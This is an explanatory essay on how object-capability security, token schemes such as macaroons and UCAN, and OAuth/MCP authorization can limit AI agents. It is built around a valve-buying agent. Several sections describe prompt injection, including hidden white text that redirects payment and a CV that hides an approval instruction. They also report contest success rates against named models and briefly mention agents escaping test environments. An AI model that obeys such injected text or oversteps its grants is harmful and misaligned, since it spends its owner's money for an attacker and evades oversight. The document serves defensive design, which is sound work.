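# Object capabilities, multi-party computation and verifiable computing as limits on AI agents

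## Software that acts for others across a network, and what there is to limit

An AI agent is software, today usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone through tools and network services. It reads text written by strangers, holds its owner's passwords and keys, and exchanges messages with programs on other people's machines. Three sets of techniques from computer security and cryptography, all older than today's models, can limit such software. Object-capability security limits what a program can do by giving it no power except through the references it receives. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) limits what the parties to a joint calculation can learn, since each contributes private data and gets back only the agreed result. Verifiable computing lets one party check that another ran a stated computation correctly, with less work than running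 it again.

Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 valves and sends an agent to buy them. The agent has a budget of 50,000 euros, a login to the company's payment service, and an instruction to pay no more than 42 euros a valve, a limit the company wants to keep secret. It reads a dozen suppliers' web pages, picks one supplier, and bargains with that supplier's agent, which runs on the supplier's machine and has a secret minimum price of 37 euros a valve. The two agents agree on a price and the purchasing agent pays. Months later, an auditor asks how the agents arrived at the price.

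The purchasing agent needs to place only one order, but its login would let it pay anyone any sum the account can cover. Negotiating also lets each side learn about the other. Every counter-offer narrows the range in which the buyer's limit of 42 can lie, and a supplier who works out that limit has no reason to charge less. Outsiders also have no way to check what was run. The auditor has some messages and a log, and cannot tell from them which model produced the order or what instructions it was given.

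Answering one of these questions leaves the other two open. An agent with a hard cap on its spending can still reveal the figure 42 in a message to the supplier. Even if the ceiling stays perfectly secret, the agent can still pay the wrong account. Proof that a particular model ran does not show that the purchase was a good one.

### Access-control lists and ambient authority

Most computers use lists to decide what a program may do. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes the table behind these lists. It has a row for everything that can act (a user, a running program) and a column for everything that needs protection (a file, a terminal). Each cell holds the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write". Storing the whole table would be wasteful because nearly all the cells are empty. A system can instead store it by column, keeping with each file a list of who may do what to it, which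 is called an access-control list. Or it can store the table by row, giving each program a list of the things it may use, and each entry in that list is called a capability.

In security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Writers on AI also use "capabilities" to mean the things a model can do. Here, "capability" has only the security meaning, and the things a model can do are called its abilities.

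Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that it is misleading to treat the rows and columns of an access table as equivalent, partly because a static table leaves out the rules by which its cells change. In practice, they add, an access-control list has to name the parties it admits, and nobody can keep such a list current for every process that starts and stops in a day. So the lists name accounts, and every program that runs under an account gets all of that account's powers.

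The result is ambient authority, which is power a program has because of the account it runs under, not because anyone granted it for the task. To open a file on a Unix system, a program passes the file's name to the operating system, which checks the program's account against the file's permissions and opens the file or refuses. The program never indicates which of its permissions it is using, or for whom. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy.

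If a buyer at the valve company starts the purchasing agent from her own account, the agent can reach whatever she can, including her mail, the supplier ledger, the payment login and other departments' shared folders. The access lists name her account and don't distinguish her requests from the agent's.

### The confused deputy

The obvious problem with this arrangement is that a program can have too much power. Less obviously, a program can have exactly the power it needs and still use it for the wrong person. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

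Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the language and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

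Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse every name in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but then somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff granted the licence. To notice that the licence made it wrong, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

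Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of powers from the customer who ran it and another from its licence, and when it opened a file it had no way to specify which set it was using. Tymshare first patched this with a system call that let a program switch between its two "hats". The patch would have protected BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and it did not cover powers over things other than files. Hardy preferred to have the customer give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a bare file name. A customer who could not write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it to pass on.

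The story also illustrates the difference between permission and authority, which are easy to confuse. A program's permission is what it may do directly, while its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. The customer had no permission to write to BILL, but he had the authority to destroy it through the compiler.

### Prompt injection

The purchasing agent can fail in the same way as the compiler. One supplier's page contains a line, in white text on a white background, stating that buyers must send payment to a new account. The agent has to read the page to compare prices. The model treats the line as part of its task and calls the payment tool with that account number. The payment service receives a valid company login and pays. As at Tymshare, the program used permission granted by one party on a target chosen by another.

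Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it as a mismatch of authority. Someone who writes a web page is entitled to decide what it contains, but that gives them no right to redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, attribute the vulnerability to a division of roles. The model that chooses an action, the user who asked for it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties, and the service can learn very little from a valid credential about what the user wanted.

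Common software for building agents does little to close the gap by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools or actions an agent may use. None, as shipped, checks whether the particular values in a call, an account number for instance, are ones the owner has approved. In a test against a mock merchant, a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account went straight through LangChain's normal path. Mellafe Zuvic wrote that call in advance instead of coaxing it out of a model, so the test establishes what the framework does with a bad call and nothing about how often models make one. Developers can also add the missing check themselves. (The "capability gates" of the title are menus of tools, and have no connection with capabilities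 in Lampson's or Hardy's sense.)

Some evidence on how often models make such calls comes from a large public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with model developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

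Those percentages are hard to apply to the valve purchase. The contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which tool call to aim for. A real attacker would rarely have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for one-turn attacks. On the other hand, the rates count every draft. Contestants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and about 13% of those succeeded. The success rate also stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, and a real attacker can publish many pages. If attempts were independent, which is surely not quite true, 200 of them at 0.5% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The models date from 2025, and Gray Swan has rerun the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the figures don't show how today's models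 rank.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that a language model can be misled like Hardy's compiler, but thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". His example is a job applicant who hides, in the text of a CV, an instruction to approve the application. SQL injection, an older attack, also passes off data as commands, in that case to a database, but programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next.

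*Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes traditional confused deputies, which are unsure which master they are serving, from language models, which can be unsure what their master meant. Hardy's compiler already kept its two jobs apart in its own code and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which one it was doing, which capabilities supplied. But Miller and colleagues state that this remedy works as long as the program uses each capability for its intended purpose. A model that mistakes a supplier's sentence for its owner's wish may well use the right capability for a purpose its owner did not intend. Capabilities can still limit what the model has access to when that happens.

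David C relays a similar, simple rule: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would work well for an agent that only summarises mail. But the purchasing agent has to place an order based on what it reads on the supplier's page, so somebody has to decide what information from that page it may use when it pays.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the phrase "confused deputy" only to an agent that uses a permission its own user lacks. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access. This definition closely matches Hardy's story, in which the culprit was the customer who ran the compiler, but it excludes the valve purchase, because the company is allowed to spend its own money. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies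 the phrase to any agent that serves an attacker's ends because of injected text. This wider sense is more useful for agents that read what strangers write.

### Four adversaries

Hostile text is one of several threats to the purchase. Without any outsider's involvement, the agent may pursue its task by means its owner would never have approved, as in the 2026 escapes from test environments discussed in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*. If the agent runs on a rented server, the server's operator may also be hostile, and can read its memory, copy the keys in it, or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer pays for. Papers on agent security often omit this case. *Delegation Without Trust*, for example, considers four adversaries who use injected text, stolen credentials or a compromised helper agent, but none of them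 owns the machine.

The supplier's agent may also be hostile. It can probe for the ceiling, lie about its own rules, or send messages that claim authority it does not have. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a similar attack within one organisation, in which a compromised agent with few privileges forges a message and a more privileged agent accepts it as genuine. A supplier in a negotiation has a more obvious motive to try this.

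| Adversary | Object capabilities | Multi-party computation | Verifiable computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Limit the damage; the model may still follow the text | Helps only with secrets the model never reads | Little help: a fooled model can run correctly |
| Misbehaving agent | Block whatever the agent has no capability for | Helps where an action needs a key split among several holders | Can show that an action followed a stated policy |
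| Hostile host machine | No help: the host can use any capability it stores | Protects secrets spread over machines that do not all collude | Exposes a wrong result; does not hide data from the host |
| Hostile counterpart | Limit what it can do with the access it receives | Hides the price ceiling | Checks its claims about what it ran |

The weakness of object capabilities in the host machine row goes back to an assumption already present in Lampson. He showed that two programs that distrust each other can still work together safely if the system underneath stamps every message with the sender's number. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. Both programs have to trust the system that applies the stamp, which is reasonable enough on the buyer's own computer. There is no such system between the manufacturer's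 machine and the supplier's, so anything that must be unforgeable there has to be made so by cryptography.

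## Object capabilities: references that carry permission

Every program on a single computer already depends on the operating system. Besides marking messages with the sender's number, the operating system can hold the references that programs need to access anything, and prevent programs from forging them. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) proposed this for computers that ran many people's programs at once. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) credits Dennis and Van Horn with the word "capability".

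In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory or an input/output function, and records which uses it permits, for instance reading but not writing. The program cannot access the entries directly. It refers to them by number, so a request for entry 3 fails if the list has no entry 3.

A computation could also call a procedure that belonged to someone else. The procedure ran with its owner's list of capabilities, plus a copy of one that the caller chose from its own list. Hardy's preferred repair for the Tymshare compiler works in much the same way. The earlier design was about a dozen years old when the compiler destroyed the billing records.

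Their system was looser than later ones in one respect, because a program could sometimes get access just by knowing a user's name. An instruction called `link`, which the object-capability model does not have, took the name and returned a reference to that user's top directory. From there the program could reach anything the user had not marked private.

### Four ways to get a reference

By 1973 several researchers had noticed that capabilities behave much like references in object-oriented programming. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the combined model, in which an object consists of code and state, and its state is a collection of references to other objects. An object can affect others only by sending messages along references it holds, and those messages can carry further references. The model does not protect plain data in this way, because anyone who can work out a number,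 such as a private key, has it. Miller therefore reserves the word "capability" for references to things other than data. The model can keep the purchasing agent from reading the company's mail, but it cannot remove the agent's knowledge of the price limit.

An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- *Initial conditions*: it already held the reference when the analysis began. The company's finance program, say, starts with a reference to the bank account.
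- *Parenthood*: it created the other object, and at that moment it holds the only reference to it.
- *Endowment*: its creator gave it the reference at birth, out of those the creator held.
- *Introduction*: another object that held references to both parties sent it the reference in a message.

Under these rules, two groups of objects with no chain of references between them stay separate forever, whatever code they run. After the start, an object x can gain a reference to z in only three ways: x creates z; an object that holds a reference to z creates x and gives it that reference; or an object that holds references to both x and z sends x a message containing z. In each case, either a chain of references already joined x and z, or one of the two is new and joins its creator's group. The direction of the references doesn't matter here, since a reply can carry references back to the caller.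 Miller and Shapiro put this as "only connectivity begets connectivity" in *Paradigm Regained* (2003).

If no chain of references leads from the purchasing agent to the company's mail, text on a supplier's page can't create one, even if the model follows that text exactly. The guarantee covers only objects inside the system. It doesn't cover what happens beyond a network connection, which Miller treats as a "device", an object with unexplained links to the outside world.

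The rules also depend on the programming language or operating system preventing programs from forging a reference, reading another object's private state, or communicating through a shared global variable. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates forgery with file names. Anyone can type any string, so a file name can identify a file but cannot safely serve as the permission to open it. C++ also allows forgery, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary integer into a pointer. Java prevents this but, as Miller points out, still allows global variables through which two objects can communicate without holding references to each other.

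### A purse, a forwarder and a membrane

In this model, a reference gives full and permanent access to the object it points to. To grant less, a programmer writes a small intermediary object and shares a reference to it instead. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one this way is called attenuation.

Suppose the company wants to let its agent buy sample valves for at most 200 euros in total. The finance program, which holds the bank account, makes a purse:

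```
make_purse(account, limit):
    left = limit
    object purse:
        pay(payee, amount):
            if amount <= 0 or amount > left: refuse
            left = left - amount
            account.pay(payee, amount)
    return purse
```

The agent receives the purse but not the account. If it pays 120 euros from a full purse of 200, 80 remain. A request for 100 then fails, while a request for 80 succeeds and empties the purse. The purse also rejects negative amounts. This check is easy to forget, but without it, a "payment" of minus 1,000 euros from a full purse would raise the allowance to 1,200. The purse subtracts each amount before paying it, so a second request that arrives during a slow bank transfer can't spend the same money.

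The purse limits how much the agent can spend, but not who receives the money. If `payee` is an account number, the agent could take it from the hidden line on the supplier's page as easily as from the owner. The company would then lose up to 200 euros, rather than as much as the login gives access to. In a stricter version, `payee` must be a reference to a supplier that the company has approved, and the agent cannot construct such a reference from text on a web page.

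The company may also want to take the purse back. Redell described the standard method in 1974, and Miller and Shapiro present it as the "caretaker":

```
make_revocable(target):
    object forwarder:
        on any message m:
            if target is none: refuse
            return target.m
    object revoker:
        revoke():
            target = none
    return forwarder, revoker
```

The finance program gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the revoker. While `target` points to the purse, the forwarder passes every message along, so the agent can use the forwarder just like the purse. After `revoke()`, the agent still holds a reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer does anything. If the agent has given the forwarder to a helper program, the helper loses access at the same moment.

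Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that this simple forwarder works only if the target never hands out a direct reference to itself. More generally, the forwarder passes replies through unchanged, including any references they contain. Say the company gives its agent a revocable reference to the supplier ledger, and the agent asks the ledger for one supplier's record. The reply contains a direct reference to the record, so the agent can keep reading and editing the record after the company revokes the ledger reference.

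A membrane fixes this by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in both directions:

```
make_membrane(root):
    open = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is data: return x
        object wrapper:
            on any message m(arguments):
                if not open: refuse
                result = x.m(wrap each argument)
                return wrap(result)
        return wrapper
    close():
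        open = false
    return wrap(root), close
```

Now the agent gets a wrapped ledger, which returns wrapped records, which return wrapped contacts, and so on. A single call to `close()` disables all of them. Arguments need wrapping too, because otherwise an object inside the membrane could leak an unwrapped reference through something the agent had passed in. A production version would also recognise its own wrappers when they come back, to avoid wrapping them again. Data crosses the membrane unwrapped, so closing it cannot take back what the agent has already read or copied.

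### Permission and authority

All three patterns rely on the difference between permission and authority. The agent with the purse has no permission to use the bank account, but it has the authority to spend 200 euros from it. A security check that lists only permissions would miss this authority, because the agent is connected to the account only through another object.

Miller and Shapiro argue that researchers had spent some thirty years studying permissions almost exclusively. The usual analysis starts from the current arrangement of references and works out which other arrangements could arise if every program were hostile. This is cautious, but it assumes that the purse would cooperate with the agent. The purse holds a reference to the account and could pass it to the agent, so under this analysis the agent may end up with all the money.

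Miller orders the possible estimates by size:

> eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

Eventual authority is what the program will actually be able to bring about. The topology-based bound uses only the arrangement of references, while the behaviour-based bound also uses the code of some of the objects. In the purse example, the topology-based bound is the whole account and the behaviour-based bound is 200 euros. Eventual authority might turn out to be 168 euros, if circumstances allow the agent only four samples at 42 euros each. In general, nobody can calculate it in advance, because it depends on how all the programs involved behave. Both bounds are safe, meaning that nothing outside them can happen. The smaller bound is far more useful, and it requires somebody to check that the few lines of the purse's code are right, but not to predict what the language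 model will do.

The same distinction affects the meaning of "least privilege", the old rule that a program should have only the powers its job requires. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the program two open channels, which are all that `cat` needs. Today's systems still run `cat` with the user's full powers, but they could remove those powers and the command would still work, whereas removing them from `cp` would break it.

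Miller and Shapiro add that in object-capability programming such reductions "mostly happen naturally". They offer this as their experience and give no measurements.

### Three objections

Critics have long complained that capabilities are merely access lists in another form, that nobody can revoke them, and that they cannot confine a program. *Capability Myths Demolished* tries to refute all three claims. In *Notice of New Thread*, Miller (2003) reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper, and he invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince".

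The complaint about access lists is based on the rows and columns of Lampson's table. Miller and colleagues note that the table lacks rules for changing its cells, and they also draw attention to the direction of the references. An access list is stored with the file and points to users, so a program needs a separate way to specify which file it means. With capabilities, the program holds a reference that points to the file, which both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. No access-list system can combine the two, because its permissions point to users instead of files.

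The other differences they describe are less fundamental. One is that access-list systems rely on accounts, and another is that these systems attach the right to change permissions to the file, not the program. They present these as facts about every system they knew in 2003, but nothing in the table requires them. Phones now commonly treat each app as a separate party, as Habitat Chronicles mentions, which narrows the practical gap but doesn't remove the need for separate names.

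On revocation, Miller and colleagues concede that the critics are literally right: once a program holds a capability in the object model, nobody else can take it away. Their answer is the forwarder, which makes the capability useless instead. This requires a system in which one object can stand in for another and pass on any message, including kinds its programmer never anticipated. It also requires foresight. If the company gives its agent the account itself on Monday, it cannot put a forwarder in between on Tuesday. (Dennis and Van Horn did provide literal revocation in one case: a program could erase entries from the list of a subordinate program that it had created.)

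Forwarders also make auditing harder. In 1984, Karger and Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of direct permissions would omit any program that reaches the object through a forwarder. Miller and Shapiro take this as further evidence that analysing permissions alone is useless, and they are right that the list would mislead. But the officer still needs to know who has access, and to find out she would have to trace the forwarders and understand what each one does.

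Confinement means keeping a program from passing on what it has received. In the object model, a program needs a reference to the recipient before it can send anything. The critics leave out this requirement when they reason that anyone who holds a capability can copy it for anyone else, as people do with door keys. To keep the purchasing agent from sharing its purse with another program, the company makes sure that no chain of references joins the two.

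Boebert made a more careful version of the objection in 1984. He considered a military rule that lets programs with high clearance read low-level files but never write to them, so that secrets cannot leak downwards. In his example, a low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level file and stores a copy of the capability in that file. A high-level program that reads the file can then use the capability to write secrets there.

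Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works wherever a capability is a string of bits that any file can hold, unless the designers have added protection. It fails if the system keeps capabilities apart from data, because permission to read data from a file then doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it. They cite a formal proof that controlling the two kinds of transfer separately is enough to enforce both confinement and Boebert's rule. Most of the capability systems they survey keep capabilities and data apart. But this separation is an extra assumption, and it becomes harder to maintain when capabilities have to cross a network as bits.

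In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of the paper by Miller and colleagues, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. That seems unfair as applied to the forwarder, which needs only ordinary objects and messages. The complaint is stronger against the paper's reply to Boebert, whose argument did hold for capabilities as he defined them. However, Dennis and Van Horn's original lists already kept capabilities out of the reach of programs.

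Confinement also depends on who starts the program. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer does not trust. She can see that no wires come out of the box, so she can safely enter her financial data. With software, she gets the same assurance by accepting only the manufacturer's code and starting the program herself, with references she has chosen. If the manufacturer offers the calculator as a website, she cannot know what it is already connected to. Similarly, a company whose agent uses a language model on a vendor's server can confine the software around the model, but not the vendor's machine. Miller and Shapiro consider only communication through messages, not covert signals such as a program varying how long it takes.

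### Capability systems in use

Unix came close to capabilities by accident. When a program opens a file, it gets a "file descriptor", a small number that refers to an entry in a table kept by the operating system, much like a position on Dennis and Van Horn's list. Miller and colleagues regard descriptors as nearly equivalent to object capabilities. The main difference is that an access list controls the channels through which programs send descriptors to each other. (The feature that Unix-like systems call "POSIX capabilities" is something else, a fixed set of flags for broad administrative powers, such as changing the owner of any file.)

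Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, builds on descriptors. A program first opens whatever it needs and then calls `cap_enter`, a system call it cannot undo. From then on, it can't open files by full path name or connect to network addresses of its choice, and has to work with the descriptors it holds or receives from other programs. It can also narrow the rights attached to a descriptor, for example from read-write to read-only, but never widen them. Existing programs usually need some changes because many open files only when they need them.

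seL4 goes further and uses capabilities throughout. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, and programs need capabilities to use memory, to communicate and to control other programs. In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA completed a machine-checked proof of its correctness. The proof establishes that the kernel's C code, fewer than 10,000 lines at the time, does only what a formal specification allows, which rules out whole classes of errors such as buffer overflows inside the kernel.

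Later proofs showed that a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn information (confidentiality) unless the capabilities in the system allow it to. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

These results hold for particular versions and configurations of the kernel. The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as specified and that the start-up code, the small parts written in assembly language and the handling of processor caches are correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy, or some other mechanism must restrain them. The security proofs also assume that the initial capabilities were distributed correctly, and the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. The kernel proofs do not extend to the programs that run on top, so seL4 will run the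 purse even if it lacks its check for negative amounts.

CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts capabilities into the processor. It replaces ordinary memory pointers with longer ones that include the range of addresses a program may use and what it may do there. The hardware marks each genuine pointer with a hidden tag bit. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the result no longer works as a pointer. This stops the C++ trick of turning an integer into a pointer, and it separates capabilities from data in the way the reply to Boebert requires. Arm has built a prototype processor called Morello on this design. CHERI protects memory but doesn't handle payments or suppliers, so software would still have to provide the purse.

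WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, applies the idea to programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format that runs in browsers and on servers. A WebAssembly program can use only the functions its host supplies, so it can't call the operating system directly. WASI's file functions reach files through directories that the host has opened for the program in advance. This protection depends on the runtime that enforces it having no serious bugs and on the host choosing directories carefully. If the host opens the user's entire home directory, the program can read everything in it.

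## Passing capabilities between machines

The manufacturer's machine and the supplier's exchange only bits, which anyone on the network can copy or make up, so cryptography has to provide the protection that an operating system gives the capability list on a single computer. In live-reference protocols, each machine keeps its own list and uses cryptography to verify who is at the other end of the connection. In token designs, the permission is a piece of data with an attached code that nobody can compute without the right key.

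### Live references: CapTP and OCapN

The Capability Transport Protocol (CapTP) lets a program send messages to an object on another machine almost as if the object were local. It began with E, a programming language of the late 1990s, and several incompatible versions now exist. OCapN, the Object Capability Network, is a project to agree on a common version.

Suppose a haulier's machine hosts an object that books delivery slots, and the purchasing agent holds a reference to it. Lemmer-Webber explains in *What is CapTP, and what does it enable?* that the agent's program works with a local stand-in for the remote object, and that on the network the reference is only a whole number shared by the two machines. To book a slot, the agent's machine asks the haulier's machine to deliver a message to number 5, for example. The haulier's machine looks up 5 in its table for that connection. Tallon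 notes in the talk *ocapn the secure decentralized protocol of the future* that 5 may refer to a different object on another connection.

The agent's machine can send any number, but only numbers that the haulier's machine has assigned on that connection refer to anything. An outsider who learns one of these numbers cannot use it, because OCapN requires a connection into which third parties cannot insert messages.

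The agent needs some way to get its first reference. capOS's *Research* (2026), a design note for an operating system, describes the usual one, called a sturdyref, which consists of the machine's address and a secret number for one object. A sturdyref is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who presents it can fetch a live reference to that object, so the secret number must be hard to guess.

Introductions are harder, because a number has meaning only between two machines. Suppose the purchasing agent on machine A wants the supplier's agent on machine B to book its own slot with the haulier on machine C. A could relay every message, but then it would have to stay online and each booking would take a detour. OCapN uses a handoff instead. The early working notes *explain captp* list the fields of the certificates, and the capOS note gives the current message names:

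1. A sends C a `deposit-gift` message with its reference to the booking object and a gift number, say 25.
2. A writes a certificate that contains B's public key, C's address, the identity of the connection between A and C, and the gift number. A signs it with the key it uses on that connection and sends it to B.
3. B connects to C, if it has not already done so. It wraps A's certificate in one of its own, adds the identity of the connection between B and C and a counter, signs the result, and sends it in a `withdraw-gift` message.
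4. C checks A's signature against the key it knows for A, and B's signature against the key in A's certificate. It also checks that B's certificate belongs to this connection and that the counter is new.
5. C assigns the booking object a number on its connection with B, say 2, and deletes the gift.

B and C can now communicate directly, even if A shuts down. An OCapN developer explains in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) that a gift's number has to be unique only between the giver and the machine that hosts the object, so gift 25 from A cannot clash with gift 25 from someone else. An eavesdropper who copies A's certificate cannot redeem it without B's private key, and the counter stops B from redeeming it twice.

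B can still book slots on behalf of a fourth party by relaying messages. The capOS note goes further and treats everything on a remote machine as one adversary that holds all the references any of its objects has received. A language or kernel on that machine may keep the objects separate, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

A direct handoff also leaves A with less control over B's access. If A had given B a forwarder on A's own machine, like the caretaker inside a single system, A could cut B off at any time. After a direct handoff, A can do so only if it asked C beforehand to create a revocable version of the booking object.

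Live references are in commercial use. Programs on Cloudflare's Workers platform can make object-capability calls to each other using Cap'n Proto, a relative of CapTP. Handoffs among three parties are less settled. kumavis, a developer working on a JavaScript version of OCapN, reported in *Comparing OCapN and CapnWeb* (2025) that Cloudflare's newer browser protocol, Cap'n Web, connected only pairs of machines. OCapN specifies handoffs, but its specifications are still drafts. According to the capOS note, an April 2026 release of Goblins, OCapN's main implementation, broke compatibility with earlier releases and fixed a flaw in one type of connection that let attackers obtain signatures they should not have had. *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, by serefayar, proposes giving each AI agent its own isolated unit in such a network. It includes no measurements, and serefayar concedes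 that adoption is limited and the tools are immature.

### Macaroons

A live reference stops working when its connection breaks, but a token can be stored in a file for a week, pass through several programs, and still work.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced one such token, the macaroon, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody without it can feasibly produce the code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

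Suppose the payment service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon for the company's account by choosing an identifier, `id`, and computing a first signature. Each condition that anyone adds produces a new signature, with the old one as the key:

```
sig_0     = HMAC(K, id)
sig_(i+1) = HMAC(sig_i, condition_i)
```

The finance program receives `id` and `sig_0`. It wants the purchasing agent to make only small payments, so it adds a condition and computes the next signature:

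```
condition_0 = "payment <= 200 euros"
sig_1       = HMAC(sig_0, condition_0)
```

The agent gets `id`, `condition_0` and `sig_1`, but not `sig_0`. It then asks a helper program to pay for samples from one supplier, and narrows the token again:

```
condition_1 = "payee = supplier 12"
sig_2       = HMAC(sig_1, condition_1)
```

The helper receives `id`, both conditions and `sig_2`. When it asks to pay 120 euros to supplier 12, the payment service starts from K, computes all three signatures in turn, and compares the last with the one in the token. They match, and the payment meets both conditions, so the service makes the payment.

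If the helper deletes `condition_1` to pay someone else, the service computes `sig_1`, which doesn't match `sig_2`. To make the shortened token work, the helper would need `sig_1` itself. It has only a code computed with `sig_1` as the key, and HMAC doesn't let it recover the key. Adding a condition takes nothing but `sig_2`, which the helper has. It could add "payment <= 5,000 euros", but every condition must hold, so the limit of 200 would still apply. (The service also has to refuse any token with a condition it does not understand, or a misspelt limit would be no limit.)

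The agent still has `sig_1`, so narrowing the token restricts the helper and leaves the agent's own power unchanged.

Unlike the purse, a macaroon cannot record how much is left to spend. It is data that does not change when used, so the helper could make 120-euro payments all day. To enforce a total, the payment service has to keep a running count for each `id`. Anyone who holds a macaroon can also read its conditions. If the company put "price <= 42 euros a valve" in a token and let the supplier see it, the supplier would know the highest price the company would accept.

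Some conditions depend on another service. For instance, the company may want its approval service to agree to each payment. Whoever adds this condition picks a fresh key and encrypts it twice, once for the approval service and once so that the payment service can recover it during its check. If the approval service agrees, it uses the key to create a second macaroon, which the helper presents together with the first, so the two services never have to contact each other.

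### Tokens that anyone can verify

The payment service needs K to check a macaroon, but anyone with K can also create macaroons without conditions. The service therefore can't safely share K with the supplier's agent, and without K the agent can't check whether the buyer's token is genuine. Biscuit and UCAN solve this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

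A Biscuit token is a chain of blocks. The issuer signs the first block, which includes a fresh public key, and hands over the matching private key with the token. To restrict the token, a holder adds a block containing conditions and another fresh public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes on only the newest private key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify each block's signature in turn. A recipient can't drop the last block, because the shorter token works only with a private key that the previous holder kept.

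UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) identifies each party by a public key. A party delegates a power, such as booking slots until Friday, by signing a statement that grants it to another party. To use the power, the last recipient signs the request with its own private key and attaches the chain of statements. A thief who copies the chain but not that private key cannot use it. Biscuit does not prevent the use of copied tokens by default, because each token includes the private key its holder needs.

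### OAuth scopes and the Model Context Protocol

Most online services today use OAuth rather than macaroons or UCAN. OAuth is the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may access a calendar. The app sends the user to an authorization server, which asks for consent and issues an access token. The token's limits are called scopes, which are short labels, such as `files:read`, that each service defines.

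An OAuth scope usually names a kind of operation but not the object or the amount. A scope such as `payments:write` would cover both the honest supplier's account and the one in the hidden text. OAuth has extensions for more detailed requests, but the holder of an ordinary token still has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one, whereas a macaroon's most useful property is that its holder can narrow it alone.

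The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, builds on OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 28 July 2026. Authorization remains optional. Where an implementation supports it, the agent's software (the client) first calls a tool's server without a token. The server refuses the call and normally lists the scopes it requires. The client then opens the user's browser at the authorization server, and once the user approves, the client receives a token that it must attach to every later request.

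The client has to specify which server the token is for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. If the purchasing agent connects to a malicious supplier's tool server, that server receives the agent's token but cannot use it at the company's payment server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must also never forward a client's token to another service, and has to obtain a separate one instead.

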